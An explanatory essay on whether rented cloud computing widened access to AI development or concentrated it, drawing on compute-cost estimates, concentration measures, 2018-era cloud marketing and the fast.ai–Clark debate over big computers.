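# Did cloud computing democratize AI development or concentrate it?

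## What would it mean for rented computing to democratize AI?

Cloud computing means renting computers over the internet. Providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google fill data centers with machines and rent them out, by the hour or under contracts lasting years, so customers don't have to buy, house or repair them. Artificial intelligence (AI) developers are among the heaviest users, because modern AI models take more calculation than most organizations can do on their own machines. Around 2018, many people in the field expected this rental market to let anyone build advanced AI. Others have thought it could concentrate AI development, because a handful of companies own the machines everyone else depends on. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about what "democratizing AI" means. The term has several meanings, and the same evidence can support one and count against another.

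### Training, inference and the hourly bill

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a program uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training is the calculation that sets those numbers. To train a language model, the program predicts the next word in a stretch of text, measures how far off it was and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. Inference is the use of the trained model to answer requests.

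Both consist almost entirely of huge amounts of simple arithmetic. People in the field call computing capacity "compute", and use the same word for the total calculation a job takes, which they count in floating-point operations (FLOP). The usual tool is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip originally developed for drawing images that does many operations in parallel. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips do similar work.

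A single chip is far too slow for a large training run. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision typical of training. At that speed, a run of 10^26 operations would take one H100 more than 3,000 years and ten thousand of them nearly four months. (A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to notify the government of runs above 10^26 operations.) The chips also have to exchange partial results throughout the run, so spare chips scattered around the world are a poor substitute for chips in one place. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers typically train on clusters concentrated in large data centers to minimize the time lost to communication.

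Inference needs many chips for a different reason. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the calculation that training took, but a popular service produces answers all day for millions of people. Sastry and colleagues judged that inference already used most AI compute. The split varies by company. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used roughly half of its compute for inference in 2025 and the rest for research and training.

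Renting changes how developers pay for computing. *A View of Cloud Computing*, a 2010 article in *Communications of the ACM*, lists three things that were new about the cloud: seemingly unlimited machines on demand, no up-front commitment, and the ability to pay for short periods and stop. The article also notes that 1,000 servers for one hour cost the same as one server for 1,000 hours. This matters for AI because a small team can briefly use as many servers as a large one to finish its work sooner.

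In mid-October 2026, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At the lower price, eight H100s cost about $530 a day. The run of 10^26 operations would take about 28 million chip-hours even at full speed and cost about $76 million, if a provider had enough chips available at that price. Renting saves the developer from buying the chips but doesn't reduce the chip-hours needed.

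Customers also do not all gain equally from paying by the hour. *A View of Cloud Computing* gives the example of a service that needs 500 servers at noon, 100 at midnight and 300 on average. An owner must buy enough servers for the peak and so pays for 12,000 server-hours a day, while a renter pays only for the 7,200 used. Renting is cheaper as long as its hourly price is below about 1.7 times the cost of owning. The saving comes entirely from not paying for idle servers. A university group that trains for two weeks and then spends two months on the results would leave its own machines idle most of the time. A company that keeps its chips busy day and night for years has very little idle time, so its case for renting has to rest on something else, such as the provider's lower running costs or ability to supply a finished data center quickly.

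The biggest renters have moved away from the hourly model. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly under long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (2026) lists one-year and two-year terms alongside immediate access for one of Nvidia's newer chips. A customer who signs for years gives up the freedom from commitment that first attracted small firms to the cloud, but gains certainty of supply. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) treats that certainty as an advantage in itself, because high fixed costs favor firms that can pay for large projects themselves or reserve scarce capacity years ahead.

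*Platform power in AI* (Luitse, 2024) describes three layers of services that customers rent from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. At the bottom, customers rent raw computing, including chips, and can train whatever model their budget allows. In the middle, the provider supplies development tools and manages the machines underneath. At the top, customers buy a finished capability, such as facial recognition or text generation, that the provider controls completely. Customers need less skill at the higher layers, but they can also change less and take less elsewhere. Millions of people can gain access to AI through the top layer without any more organizations learning to build it.

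### What people mean by "democratize"

*Democratising AI* (Seger et al., 2023) draws the standard distinctions between four goals that are all called democratization: wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, wider distribution of its profits, and wider influence over its governance. Seger and colleagues note that these goals sometimes conflict. A cheap chatbot, for instance, brings in millions of users, but each one adds to the revenue of the company that runs it.

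Researchers who write about democratization often don't say which goal they mean. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) found that 75 percent of papers on machine learning and language technology that mention democratization state no goal for it, and 59 percent do not explain how it would come about. The goals that are stated are mostly easier access and use, especially for people without expertise. That is a good goal, and the top layer of the cloud serves it well, but it is the least demanding of the four.

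When discussing rented chips, we need to divide "development" further, because the word covers projects of very different sizes. A hospital that adapts a freely downloadable model to its own records might need those eight chips for a day. An organization that wants to match the best models in the world needs the budget of the 10^26 run and more, since developers also spend a great deal of compute on experiments that never become products. A rental market can easily make the hospital's project possible without making the larger one possible. People usually call organizations of the larger kind frontier developers, meaning that they train models at or near the highest capability of their time, though legal definitions vary.

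Writers disagree most sharply about control. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) holds that in the AI industry democratization means only broad access for businesses, and that democratic control of large language models is illusory because producing them takes so much technical and organizational effort. On this view, the owner leases out access but keeps control, as with a nuclear power station. The paper makes an exception for small, specialized systems. This is a strong argument about who can build large models but a weaker one about who can govern them, because people can have a say over something they could never build themselves. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) starts from that point and argues that democratizing AI requires democratic governance. It cites early attempts such as Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, in which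 members of the public helped write principles for a model without needing to own any chips.

Renting chips gives a customer no vote, so it has no direct bearing on that kind of democracy. It does bear on a narrower kind of control, because the owner of the chips decides who gets capacity, at what price and on what terms. This power becomes visible when supply runs short. Vipra and Myers West recount in *Computational Power and AI* that Microsoft was reportedly rationing access to its own hardware in 2023, when demand for GPUs far exceeded production.

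### How to measure concentration

The simplest measure of democratization is the number of organizations that have trained a model above some threshold of capability or compute. If the threshold is fixed, the number nearly always rises, because chips and methods improve. For example, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A threshold that moves with the leaders, such as half the compute of the largest developer, can give a very different number.

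A second approach looks at shares. One can add up the share of the largest five holders. Or one can use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which squares every participant's share and adds the squares, so that large holders weigh far more than small ones:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 1 when a single participant holds everything, and its reciprocal, 1/HHI, gives the number of equal-sized participants that would produce the same value. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the supply chain, notes that US regulators multiply the index by 10,000 and regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The index does not measure relationships between participants, a limit that *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) stresses. Two labs with equal shares count the same, even if one of them rents every chip from a company that sells a competing model.

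A company's share of AI compute depends on whether rented chips are counted by owner or by user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns them to the cloud companies that own them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, hardly appear in that count because they own very little of the hardware they use. Counted by use, OpenAI probably had the largest share at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that five companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute by then.

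An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge. In year one, an industry has 100 organizations that build models. Five use 10,000 H100-equivalents each (the number of H100s that would match a given stock of chips in peak speed), and the other 95 use 500 each. By year five, there are 1,000 builders. The five leaders now use 600,000 each, and the other 995 use 1,000 each.

| | Year one | Year five |
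|---|---|---|
| Organizations that build models | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of compute used by the largest five | 51% | 75% |
| Builders with at least 1,000 H100-equivalents | 5 | 1,000 |
| Builders with at least half the compute of the largest | 5 | 5 |
| Number of equal-sized builders with the same HHI | 18 | 9 |

Nobody in this industry has less compute than before. The number of builders has grown tenfold, the typical small builder has twice the compute it had, and the small builders together have 21 times as much. A cloud company could truthfully advertise all of this. Yet the five leaders' compute has grown sixtyfold, their share has risen by half, and no newcomer has come close to them. If three cloud companies also owned every chip in both years, this table would not change, and a table of owners would list only those three each time.

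Real efficiency gains can produce this pattern even if no company acts unfairly. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of better chips and training methods. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper to reach, so more organizations can afford it. The performance effect is that any training budget, including the largest, buys better performance. So if everyone shares in the improvements, the leaders stay ahead even as older capabilities spread. If the leaders also increase their spending faster than the rest, the gap widens. It narrows where performance has a natural ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits, which programs have done with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s.

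*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) extracted business ties between AI organizations from more than 13,000 public documents dating from November 2022 to October 2026. Among 3,677 companies, the best-connected tenth accounted for 80 percent of the ties. The paper concludes that concentration rose even as the number of companies grew. Two of its measures, the top tenth's share and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, do trend upward. But the paper describes 1/HHI, the inverse of the Herfindahl-Hirschman concentration index, as rising too, which would mean slightly less concentration. The measures likely disagree in part because many new companies with one recorded tie each would raise the top tenth's share and the Gini coefficient even if no company at the top gained ties. The data also count reported deals, so a contract for ten chips can count the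 same as one for a million, which makes them poor evidence of who holds the compute. They are still good evidence that the number of companies and concentration can rise together.

This leaves four groups whose numbers and shares can change independently. Users are the people and firms that put finished AI to work, and what matters is how many there are and what they pay. Builders of any model include everyone who trains or adapts one, down to the hospital with its eight rented chips. For them, both the count and the quality of what a modest budget buys are informative. The threshold for counting as a builder of frontier models has to move over time, because an organization that can reproduce the best model of three years ago has not joined the frontier. For owners of chips, the share held by the largest few is more informative than the count, since a developer who needs 100,000 chips in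 one place may have only a few possible suppliers even in a market with hundreds of small providers.

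## What did people expect of rented GPUs between 2018 and 2020?

Software and cloud companies were already talking about "democratizing" AI before 2018. Petersen (2017), in *Google Joins Chorus of Cloud Companies Promising to Democratize AI*, credited Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, with introducing the phrase in 2016, and noted that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was promoting the same idea. At a Google conference in March 2017, Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist recently hired by Google Cloud, called democratization the next step for the field. She meant lowering barriers to entry and providing tools to as many developers, users and businesses as possible.

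By 2018 this was the standard pitch for renting AI services, while researchers were arguing about whether rented chips would let small teams keep up with the largest companies.

### What the cloud companies offered

When the leaders of Google Cloud's AI team announced Cloud AutoML in January 2018, they wrote that they had joined the company on "a mission to democratize AI". They believed only a handful of businesses had the talent and budgets to make full use of machine learning. AutoML let customers upload pictures through a drag-and-drop page, train an image classifier on them and run it on Google's cloud. The Zoological Society of London hoped to use it to sort millions of wildlife photographs by species, which people were then doing by hand.

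AutoML relied partly on transfer learning, which takes a model already trained on a large, general collection of pictures and adjusts it using a smaller set from the customer. It also used neural architecture search, in which a computer tries many model designs and keeps the best. OpenAI counted 12,800 networks in an early search, which used 800 GPUs for 28 days. AutoML's customers got some of the benefit of that research, and Google said they could have a finished model in as little as a day.

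Li (July 2018) wrote in *Empowering businesses and developers to do more with AI* that Google wanted to "democratize that power for everyone and every business". She described AutoML as a product for customers who fall between experts who build models from scratch and those who are content with Google's ready-made ones.

Amazon made much the same promise. Matt Wood ran deep learning and AI at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. In an interview that month for an AWS-sponsored segment of SiliconANGLE's *Accessible AI* (2018), he said he wanted to spread technology that only a "very, very small number of well-funded organizations" had been able to use. When Amazon (2018) announced 13 new machine learning services in November, Swami Sivasubramanian, its vice president for machine learning, said they were for all customers, "no matter their size, budget, experience, or skill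 level".

Most of those services helped people use or customize AI, with tools that read scanned documents, recommend products and forecast sales. A few, including a new machine with eight Nvidia V100 GPUs and a faster network connection, were for people who train models themselves. The emphasis made commercial sense, since Amazon estimated that its customers spent nine dollars on inference for every dollar they spent on training. Wood thought machine learning might one day bring AWS as much business as everything else it sold.

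Microsoft was the most explicit about what it meant by democratizing AI. Mitra Azizirad, who ran its AI marketing, wrote around 2018 that this meant "putting it into the hands of every employee", and described a future in which staff query company data through a chat program.

The companies promised less than the slogan suggests. They offered cheap use of AI and easier customization, and could deliver both while keeping the best models and the largest clusters for themselves. None of them promised in these announcements that a customer could train a model as good as Google's best. In December 2020, SiliconANGLE's *How AWS aims to democratize machine learning with cloud services* (2020) reported that AWS head Andy Jassy still wanted to make machine learning accessible beyond experts, so that most applications would include it within the decade.

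### The $40 training run

In August 2018 a small team set out to show that rented machines could do more than this. fast.ai, which Jeremy Howard and Rachel Thomas founded, runs free online courses in machine learning. Howard (2018), in *Now anyone can train Imagenet in 18 minutes*, described how he had worked with Andrew Shaw, a former student, and Yaroslav Bulatov of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley. ImageNet is a collection of more than a million labeled photographs that researchers widely used to test image classifiers. The team's target came from DAWNBench, a Stanford competition that timed how long entrants took to train a classifier to 93 percent accuracy. (The test counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the model's five best guesses.)

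The team rented 16 Amazon machines, each with eight V100 GPUs, and reached the target in 18 minutes. Google's best entry had taken about half an hour, also with 128 processors, on a cluster of its own TPU chips that outsiders could not rent. Howard put the total cost at around $40, including the time to set up the machines.

The arithmetic is simple:

16 machines × 8 GPUs × 0.3 hours = 38.4 GPU-hours

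$40 ÷ 38.4 GPU-hours ≈ $1.04 per GPU-hour

The price was that low because the team used "spot" machines, spare capacity that Amazon sells at a discount and can take back at short notice. Howard put the discount at about 70 percent, so the same run would have cost roughly $130 at regular prices, or about $3.50 per GPU-hour. Using spot machines meant setting up each one from scratch every time, so the team wrote software to do it automatically. Spare capacity suits a job that finishes in 18 minutes, but a developer who needs thousands of connected chips for months can't count on it.

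In the cloud, renting many machines briefly should cost the same as renting one for longer, and the experiment also shows how far this holds for AI training. The same team had earlier trained ImageNet on a single eight-GPU machine in about three hours for $25, using 24 GPU-hours. With sixteen times as many machines, it finished ten times as fast and used 60 percent more GPU-hours, largely because the chips lose time exchanging results. Waiting 18 minutes instead of three hours is still well worth the extra $15 to a researcher who wants to try something else that afternoon.

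Much of the speed came from better methods. The program trained on small versions of the photographs first, then on larger ones. Shaw cut the training time by 23 percent by finding a way to feed it whole rectangular pictures, which other researchers cropped to squares. Other tricks came from research that Google, Nvidia and the Chinese company Tencent had published. The result therefore depended on large companies sharing their methods as well as on Amazon renting out its chips.

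MIT Technology Review covered the result in *A small team of student AI coders beats Google's machine-learning code* (2018). In the article, Howard conceded that the two entries were tricky to compare because they used different hardware. Matei Zaharia, one of DAWNBench's creators, called the work impressive but said many AI tasks still needed large amounts of data and compute.

This was strong evidence for people who build modest models. Training a model on ImageNet in a public cloud had generally taken days. Howard expected radiology centers, car insurers and online shops with large picture collections to train their own classifiers. Small laboratories could now test new ideas on ImageNet, as paper reviewers often expected them to.

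### Did big computers matter?

Howard wrote his post partly to answer Jack Clark, then OpenAI's director of communications and policy. Four days earlier, in issue 106 of his weekly newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark (2018) had discussed a Tencent experiment that used 2,048 GPUs to train the same kind of ImageNet model in 6.6 minutes. Clark compared computers to telescopes, because a bigger one lets you see farther. He reasoned that deep learning proceeds by trial and error, so whoever can run more and larger experiments learns faster. He worried that research would split into "low compute" and "high compute" environments and that the gap between universities and industry would widen. In the same issue he predicted that architecture search, the technique behind Google's product for businesses without experts, would have a "rich get richer" effect. Howard quoted a blunter remark of Clark's, that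 for all the industry's talk of democratization, "advantages accrue to people with big computers".

Howard replied that he had heard versions of this claim for 25 years and that it had never been true. He listed ideas that the whole field relied on and that their inventors had developed without large computers, including dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it doesn't just memorize its examples, and Adam, a method for choosing how much to adjust each parameter. He added that anyone could now rent massive computing power on demand and pay only for what they used.

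The part of this argument about ideas was sound, and OpenAI's own numbers supported it. OpenAI measured training runs in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 10^15 operations a second for a day, or nearly 10^20 operations. It estimated that training took less than 0.0007 petaflop/s-days for the Adam paper and about 0.09 for the original Transformer, the design behind nearly all later language models. AlphaGo Zero, the program that Google's DeepMind laboratory built to play the board game Go, took about 1,860, some 20,000 times as much as the Transformer.

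But Clark was mostly talking about scale. Once a researcher with a small computer publishes an idea, a company with 2,048 GPUs can use it too, on a larger model. Howard could therefore be right about where ideas come from without Clark being wrong about who ends up with the strongest systems.

The fast.ai run doesn't show which of them was right either. Every team had to reach the same accuracy, so a team with more chips could finish sooner but could not score higher. The run also compared two entries with 128 processors each, so it tested how well the teams used similar amounts of hardware. Tencent's cluster was sixteen times as large and nearly three times as fast. Howard didn't know whether his team could match it, because Tencent's network was faster than anything Amazon then offered. But that is a small speedup for sixteen times the chips, and a small team could reasonably decide that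 it had better uses for its money.

Whether Howard was right that anyone could rent massive computing power depends on the size of the job. A student could rent 128 chips for 18 minutes, but renting them for a year at the same discounted price would have cost over a million dollars.

Clark replied to Howard in the next issue of *Import AI* and conceded a good deal. He praised the ImageNet run as democratization that would let more scientists enter the field and run large experiments, though he thought $40 was still a little too much given how many experiments people want to run. He suspected that large-scale computing might lead to major breakthroughs but said this remained to be seen, and he hoped to write down predictions that could prove him wrong.

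OpenAI produced the best evidence for Clark's side in 2020 with GPT-3, a language model with much the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, but more than a hundred times as many parameters. GPT-3 could do many tasks from a few examples in its instructions that GPT-2 did badly or not at all. Both models used the Transformer design, which researchers had developed on eight GPUs. Testing it at GPT-3's size took a computer that almost nobody could rent casually, and OpenAI had already secured its supply of computing power through a 2019 deal with Microsoft.

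### How long could the largest runs keep growing?

OpenAI had published the main evidence on scale in May 2018, three months before this exchange, in an analysis called *AI and Compute*. OpenAI estimated the computation used for well-known results that had required a lot of it for their time. The amount grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, and AlphaGo Zero in 2017. It doubled every 3.4 months, or grew roughly tenfold each year. OpenAI found a doubling time of about two years in an addendum covering 1959 to 2012.

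Better chips explain only part of this growth. OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. It believed the largest training runs in 2018 used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, though each run's share of that cost was much lower. It also reasoned that companies that already owned or could afford many chips for inference could use some of them for training. The world spent about a trillion dollars a year on computer hardware, so OpenAI saw plenty of room for growth.

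A figure of a few million dollars could support either side. A large company could easily afford it, and a group of universities might have managed it. But the figure described a single moment, and compute was growing tenfold every year, far faster than prices were falling. The sample was also deliberately limited to unusually large projects, so it is weak evidence of what an ordinary builder needed.

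In July 2018 Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out how long anyone could afford to continue. He used an earlier doubling time of 3.5 months, which means a tenfold increase in compute every 0.97 years. The price of a given amount of computing was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, depending on whether one took the long-run or the recent trend. If P is that number of years, the time T in which the cost of the largest experiment rises tenfold is given by

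1/T = 1/0.97 − 1/P

This gives about 1.05 years for the slow fall in prices and 1.3 years for the fast one. Carey's figures are 1.1 and 1.4, because in his footnotes he treats 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases per year when it is the number of years per tenfold increase. The error changes his final dates by less than a year.

He started from an estimated cost of roughly $10 million for the whole AlphaGo Zero experiment. For private companies he set the limit at $20 billion, about what Amazon or Google then spent on research and development in a year. That is 2,000 times as much, or 3.3 tenfold increases, and companies would reach it in roughly 3.5 to 4.5 years. A government prepared to spend 1 percent of US national income, as the United States did on the Manhattan Project, could keep up the growth for five or six years. New kinds of hardware that made computing a thousand times cheaper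 than expected would add another three or four years.

Carey acknowledged that these were upper limits, but he still thought Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, was making a bold prediction when he told a congressional committee that the trend would continue for five more years. The essay *On AI and Compute* describes how OpenAI's figures first looked like a sign that powerful AI was close, before Carey and others drew the opposite conclusion.

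Carey wanted to know when AI might reach human ability, and said little about who would take part. In his calculation, costs start at $10 million and rise tenfold every year or so, which takes them past $100 million in the second year and close to $1 billion in the third. At that rate, keeping up with the trend, even on rented computers, would have become too expensive for nearly everyone else long before it became too expensive for Google. Measurements going back to 2016 show that costs did rise, but much more slowly than he assumed.

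Carey wrote in a footnote that AlphaGo Zero's final training run would have cost $35 million at the $6.50 an hour that Google charged the public for its TPU chips. He guessed that Google's internal cost was about a tenth of that. A large customer could probably have negotiated a better price, but if his guess was even roughly right, a competitor renting chips from Google at list price would have paid several times as much as Google for the same calculation.

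### What a research project cost to rent

The price of a single training run, like the $40 one, leaves out most of what research costs. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) estimated the price of training several language models in the cloud, using discounted spot-style rates for the lower figure and regular hourly rates for the upper one. They then used their own records to count every training job that went into developing one of their projects, a prize-winning program for analyzing the grammar of sentences.

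Over the project's 172 days, the team ran 4,789 jobs, some of which crashed within minutes while others ran for up to nine days. Together they used 27 years of GPU time, equivalent to about 60 GPUs running constantly.

| Rented computing | Discounted price | Regular price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier, one run | about $40 | about $130 | Howard; regular price calculated from his 70 percent discount |
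| Grammar program, one run | $52 | $175 | Strubell and colleagues |
| Large version of the original Transformer, one run | $289 | $981 | Strubell and colleagues |
| GPT-2, one run | $12,902 | $43,008 | Strubell and colleagues |
| Grammar program, all 4,789 jobs | $103,000 | $350,000 | Strubell and colleagues |
| AlphaGo Zero, final run | | about $35 million | Carey |

The entry for GPT-2 helps explain the period's optimism. In 2019 it was one of the best language models in the world, and one training run on rented TPU chips would have cost about as much as a new car. Many university groups could have paid for that run, but few could also have paid for the failed and exploratory runs that come before a successful one. The grammar program cost 2,000 times as much to develop as to train once. If fast.ai's classifier had needed as many attempts, it would have cost about $190,000 instead of $40.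 Clark had made the same point about the number of experiments people want to run.

Architecture search cost even more. Strubell and colleagues estimated the cost of one search for a better translation model at $44,000 to $147,000 on Google's TPU chips and $0.9 million to $3.2 million on GPUs. The search improved the best score on a standard English-to-German test by 0.1 points.

Strubell and colleagues also saw renting differently from the cloud companies. Howard thought it opened the field to newcomers because it required no up-front expense, but Strubell and colleagues argued that the cost of building their own clusters forced poorer research groups onto Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They valued the flexibility of those services but thought academics would do better to pool their money and build shared computing centers. A server with eight GPUs cost about $20,000. They estimated that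 buying enough of them for the grammar project would have cost about $145,000 plus electricity, about half the regular cloud price, and other projects could have used the machines afterward.

Their comparison is fair but depends on the cloud price used. At the discounted rate the cloud was cheaper, at $103,000, and a shared center also has to pay for staff and a building. But renting is attractive when purchased GPUs would often sit idle, and a project that keeps 60 GPUs busy for six months leaves almost no idle time. A center shared by many research groups could keep its machines busy for years. This steady use was the stronger part of the case for a government-funded academic cloud, which they hoped would give all researchers equal access.

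OpenAI's addendum made a milder version of the same recommendation, suggesting that policymakers consider more funding for academic AI research. In March 2020 Li, who had left Google and returned to Stanford University, and the philosopher John Etchemendy called for a US national research cloud. They wanted the government, universities and industry to give academic researchers affordable access to computing power and large public datasets. Less than two years earlier, Li had announced Google's next step in democratization. Her proposal implied that commercial clouds had not given universities what they needed, a worry that Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed examined the same year using publication records. Congress then ordered a study of the idea, which led to the national research resource.

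### How many capable developers did people expect?

Most of the arguments above were about fairness in research or the pace of progress. The number of organizations able to build advanced AI would also affect regulation, because rules would have to reach all of them. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018) addressed this issue in March 2018, before *AI and Compute* appeared. Tim Hwang was then a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab.

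Hwang expected inference to become more widely available and training to become more concentrated. Specialized low-power chips would let finished models run on phones, cars and cameras, so the number of people who could use AI would keep growing. Training would still need large data centers with plenty of electricity. The most sophisticated models would therefore come from a few places, and from those with the money "to maintain or rent the computational power necessary". Hwang knew that computing power was increasingly available as a service, but did not think this would make the group large.

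Hwang also had reason to expect concentration to increase, because some methods replace collected data with computation. In 2018 many people thought data would be the main obstacle for newcomers, which favored companies that had collected a lot of it. But a robot arm can practice in a simulation, and AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Hwang suggested that a maker of farm machinery might own decades of records and still lose its advantage to a technology company that could simulate the machines. As these methods improved, the companies with the most computing power could enter other industries, while everyone else would rely on a few of them for AI as a service.

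Hwang accepted that automating model design could in theory narrow the gap between companies, since one short of experts might let a computer do their work. Google made the same case for AutoML. But Hwang expected the technique to help mostly those who already had experts and computers, at least until non-specialists could use it easily. Google tried to remove that obstacle with its product, which did make customizing models easier. Customers were still using a service that Google owned, though, as Hwang had predicted.

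The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, took a related view of countries in a 2018 report, which Matthew van der Merwe summarized for Clark's newsletter. It argued that algorithms for most civilian uses can spread quickly and are hard for any one country to hoard, while governments can build up and protect hardware and skills. Neither Hwang nor this report gave an estimate of how many companies or states would be able to train the best models.

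Hwang argued that rules about how people use AI would become harder to enforce as the number of users grew. He saw chips and their production as a practical point of control for governments because they were more centralized than software or data and easier to monitor. Later work on compute governance developed this idea. But he noted that if people could run models on their own specialized chips, those who wanted to misuse them would no longer need cloud services, where a provider might notice and stop them. Control over training might also be temporary, because methods that learn from fewer examples, or carry over what a model has learned from one task to another, could reduce the computing power that a capable system needs.

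## How much did the cost of training a leading model rise?

According to the best measurements, the cost of the largest AI training runs has risen about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. That is much slower than the roughly tenfold Carey assumed, but it still multiplies the cost by about 80 in five years. This estimate covers only the final run that produces a model, which is a small part of what a leading developer spends on computing.

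Companies rarely publish what a training run cost, so researchers estimate it from details the companies do disclose, such as the type of chip and how long the chips ran. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues at Epoch AI and Stanford University made the most thorough attempt in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024). They calculated the cost in three ways, and their figures for a single model differ several-fold because each method counts different things.

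### Three ways to price a training run

Cottier and colleagues estimate the amortized cost of a training run, which is the value the hardware lost during the run plus the cost of electricity. They don't charge the run for the chips' full price because a developer that owns its chips still has them when the run ends.

BLOOM, an open language model that an international research collaboration trained in 2022, makes a convenient example. Its final run took about 1.16 million chip-hours on Nvidia's A100, a GPU that sold for $15,000 when it came out in 2020. The chip also needs a server around it and a network to link the servers:

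$15,000 × 1.66 (rest of the server) × 1.23 (network) ≈ $30,600

Cottier and colleagues assume that AI hardware loses about 28 percent of its value a year because newer chips perform better for the same price. About a year and a half after the A100 became available, an A100 and its share of the cluster were worth around $19,000 and losing about $0.70 of value an hour. Over 1.16 million chip-hours, this comes to roughly $0.8 million, matching the published estimate. Electricity adds little to this cost.

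The second, simpler method multiplies the chip-hours by a rental price. Cottier and colleagues normally use the price for a three-year commitment, because quotes they requested from cloud providers showed that large customers can pay much less than the public rate. For BLOOM this gives $1.99 million, or about $1.71 per chip-hour. A rental price also has to cover the building, the provider's staff, its idle machines and its profit. On average, the rental method gives about twice the amortized cost.

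Cottier and colleagues could compare their estimates with independent cost figures for only two models. BLOOM's grant was about $3 million for the whole project, and the final run used 37 percent of the project's energy, which suggests that the run cost about $1.2 million. That is between the rental and amortized estimates. Meta's OPT-175B, an attempt to replicate GPT-3, ran for 793.5 hours at a reported $2,500 an hour, or nearly $2 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million for it and the amortized method only $0.7 million. Both methods were therefore within a factor of three of the independent figures, and the amortized method tends to underestimate costs for developers who rent.

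The cost of a training run depends on how close the chips come to their top speed. BLOOM's chips averaged 48 percent of theirs. Epoch AI assumes 15 to 35 percent for the main training stage on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. At October 2026 prices, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $76 million at full speed and about $230 million at a third of full speed.

The third method covers a model's whole development, including experiments, failed attempts, later adjustments and tests, along with pay and company shares for the researchers and engineers. Cottier and colleagues used records from GPT-3, BLOOM, OPT-175B and Meta's wider operations to estimate that development takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, with a median of 2.2. Their estimate of staff time is the weakest step because it relies on companies' published lists of contributors. Gemini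 Ultra, Google's leading model of 2023, had 941 contributors, and nobody outside Google knows how much time each spent on it.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, shows how far the answers diverge:

| What the figure covers | Estimate for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Final run, amortized hardware and electricity | $40 million |
| Final run at cloud rental prices | about $80 million, if GPT-4 had the average ratio |
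| Amortized hardware for the whole development | $90 million |
| Whole development, including staff | roughly $140 million to $190 million |
| Buying the training hardware | $800 million |

The fourth figure follows from hardware's share of development cost, which was 47 to 64 percent for the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in full. Staff made up 29 to 49 percent and energy 2 to 6 percent.

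The strongest argument for the cloud at this scale is that a developer without $800 million to buy the hardware could in principle have rented it for $80 million, if a provider was willing to rent out the whole cluster for just a few months. But when costs rise 2.4-fold a year, it takes only a little over two and a half years for renting enough hardware for a leading run to cost as much as buying it once did.

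Estimates for individual models are rough. Cottier and colleagues give a 90 percent range of 0.3 to 4 times the central figure for models trained on GPUs, so GPT-4's final run may have cost between $12 million and $160 million. Gemini Ultra's estimate of $30 million is less certain because Google doesn't sell its TPUs. Cottier and colleagues guessed that each one cost Google about $5,000, a figure between an estimate of the manufacturing cost and the price of a comparable GPU. It's therefore unclear whether GPT-4 cost more to train than Gemini Ultra.

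### How fast did costs grow?

The growth rate is more reliable than any single cost estimate, since an error that affects every model by the same proportion doesn't change it. Cottier and colleagues selected 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each of which ranked in the top ten for training compute when it came out. The amortized cost of the final training run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (90 percent interval 2.0 to 2.9), doubling about every nine months. Estimates based on cloud prices grew 2.5-fold a year. Leaving out models trained on TPUs raised the rate to about threefold, so if the guess about Google's costs distorts the result, it probably makes growth look too slow.

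Over five years, a cost that grows 2.0-fold a year rises 32-fold, while one that grows 2.9-fold a year rises more than 200-fold.

On average, AI chips accounted for 44 percent of the amortized cost of a final training run, other server components for 29 percent, networking for 17 percent and energy for 9 percent. Cheap electricity would therefore have made little difference to the total, although finding enough power in one place can still delay a large project.

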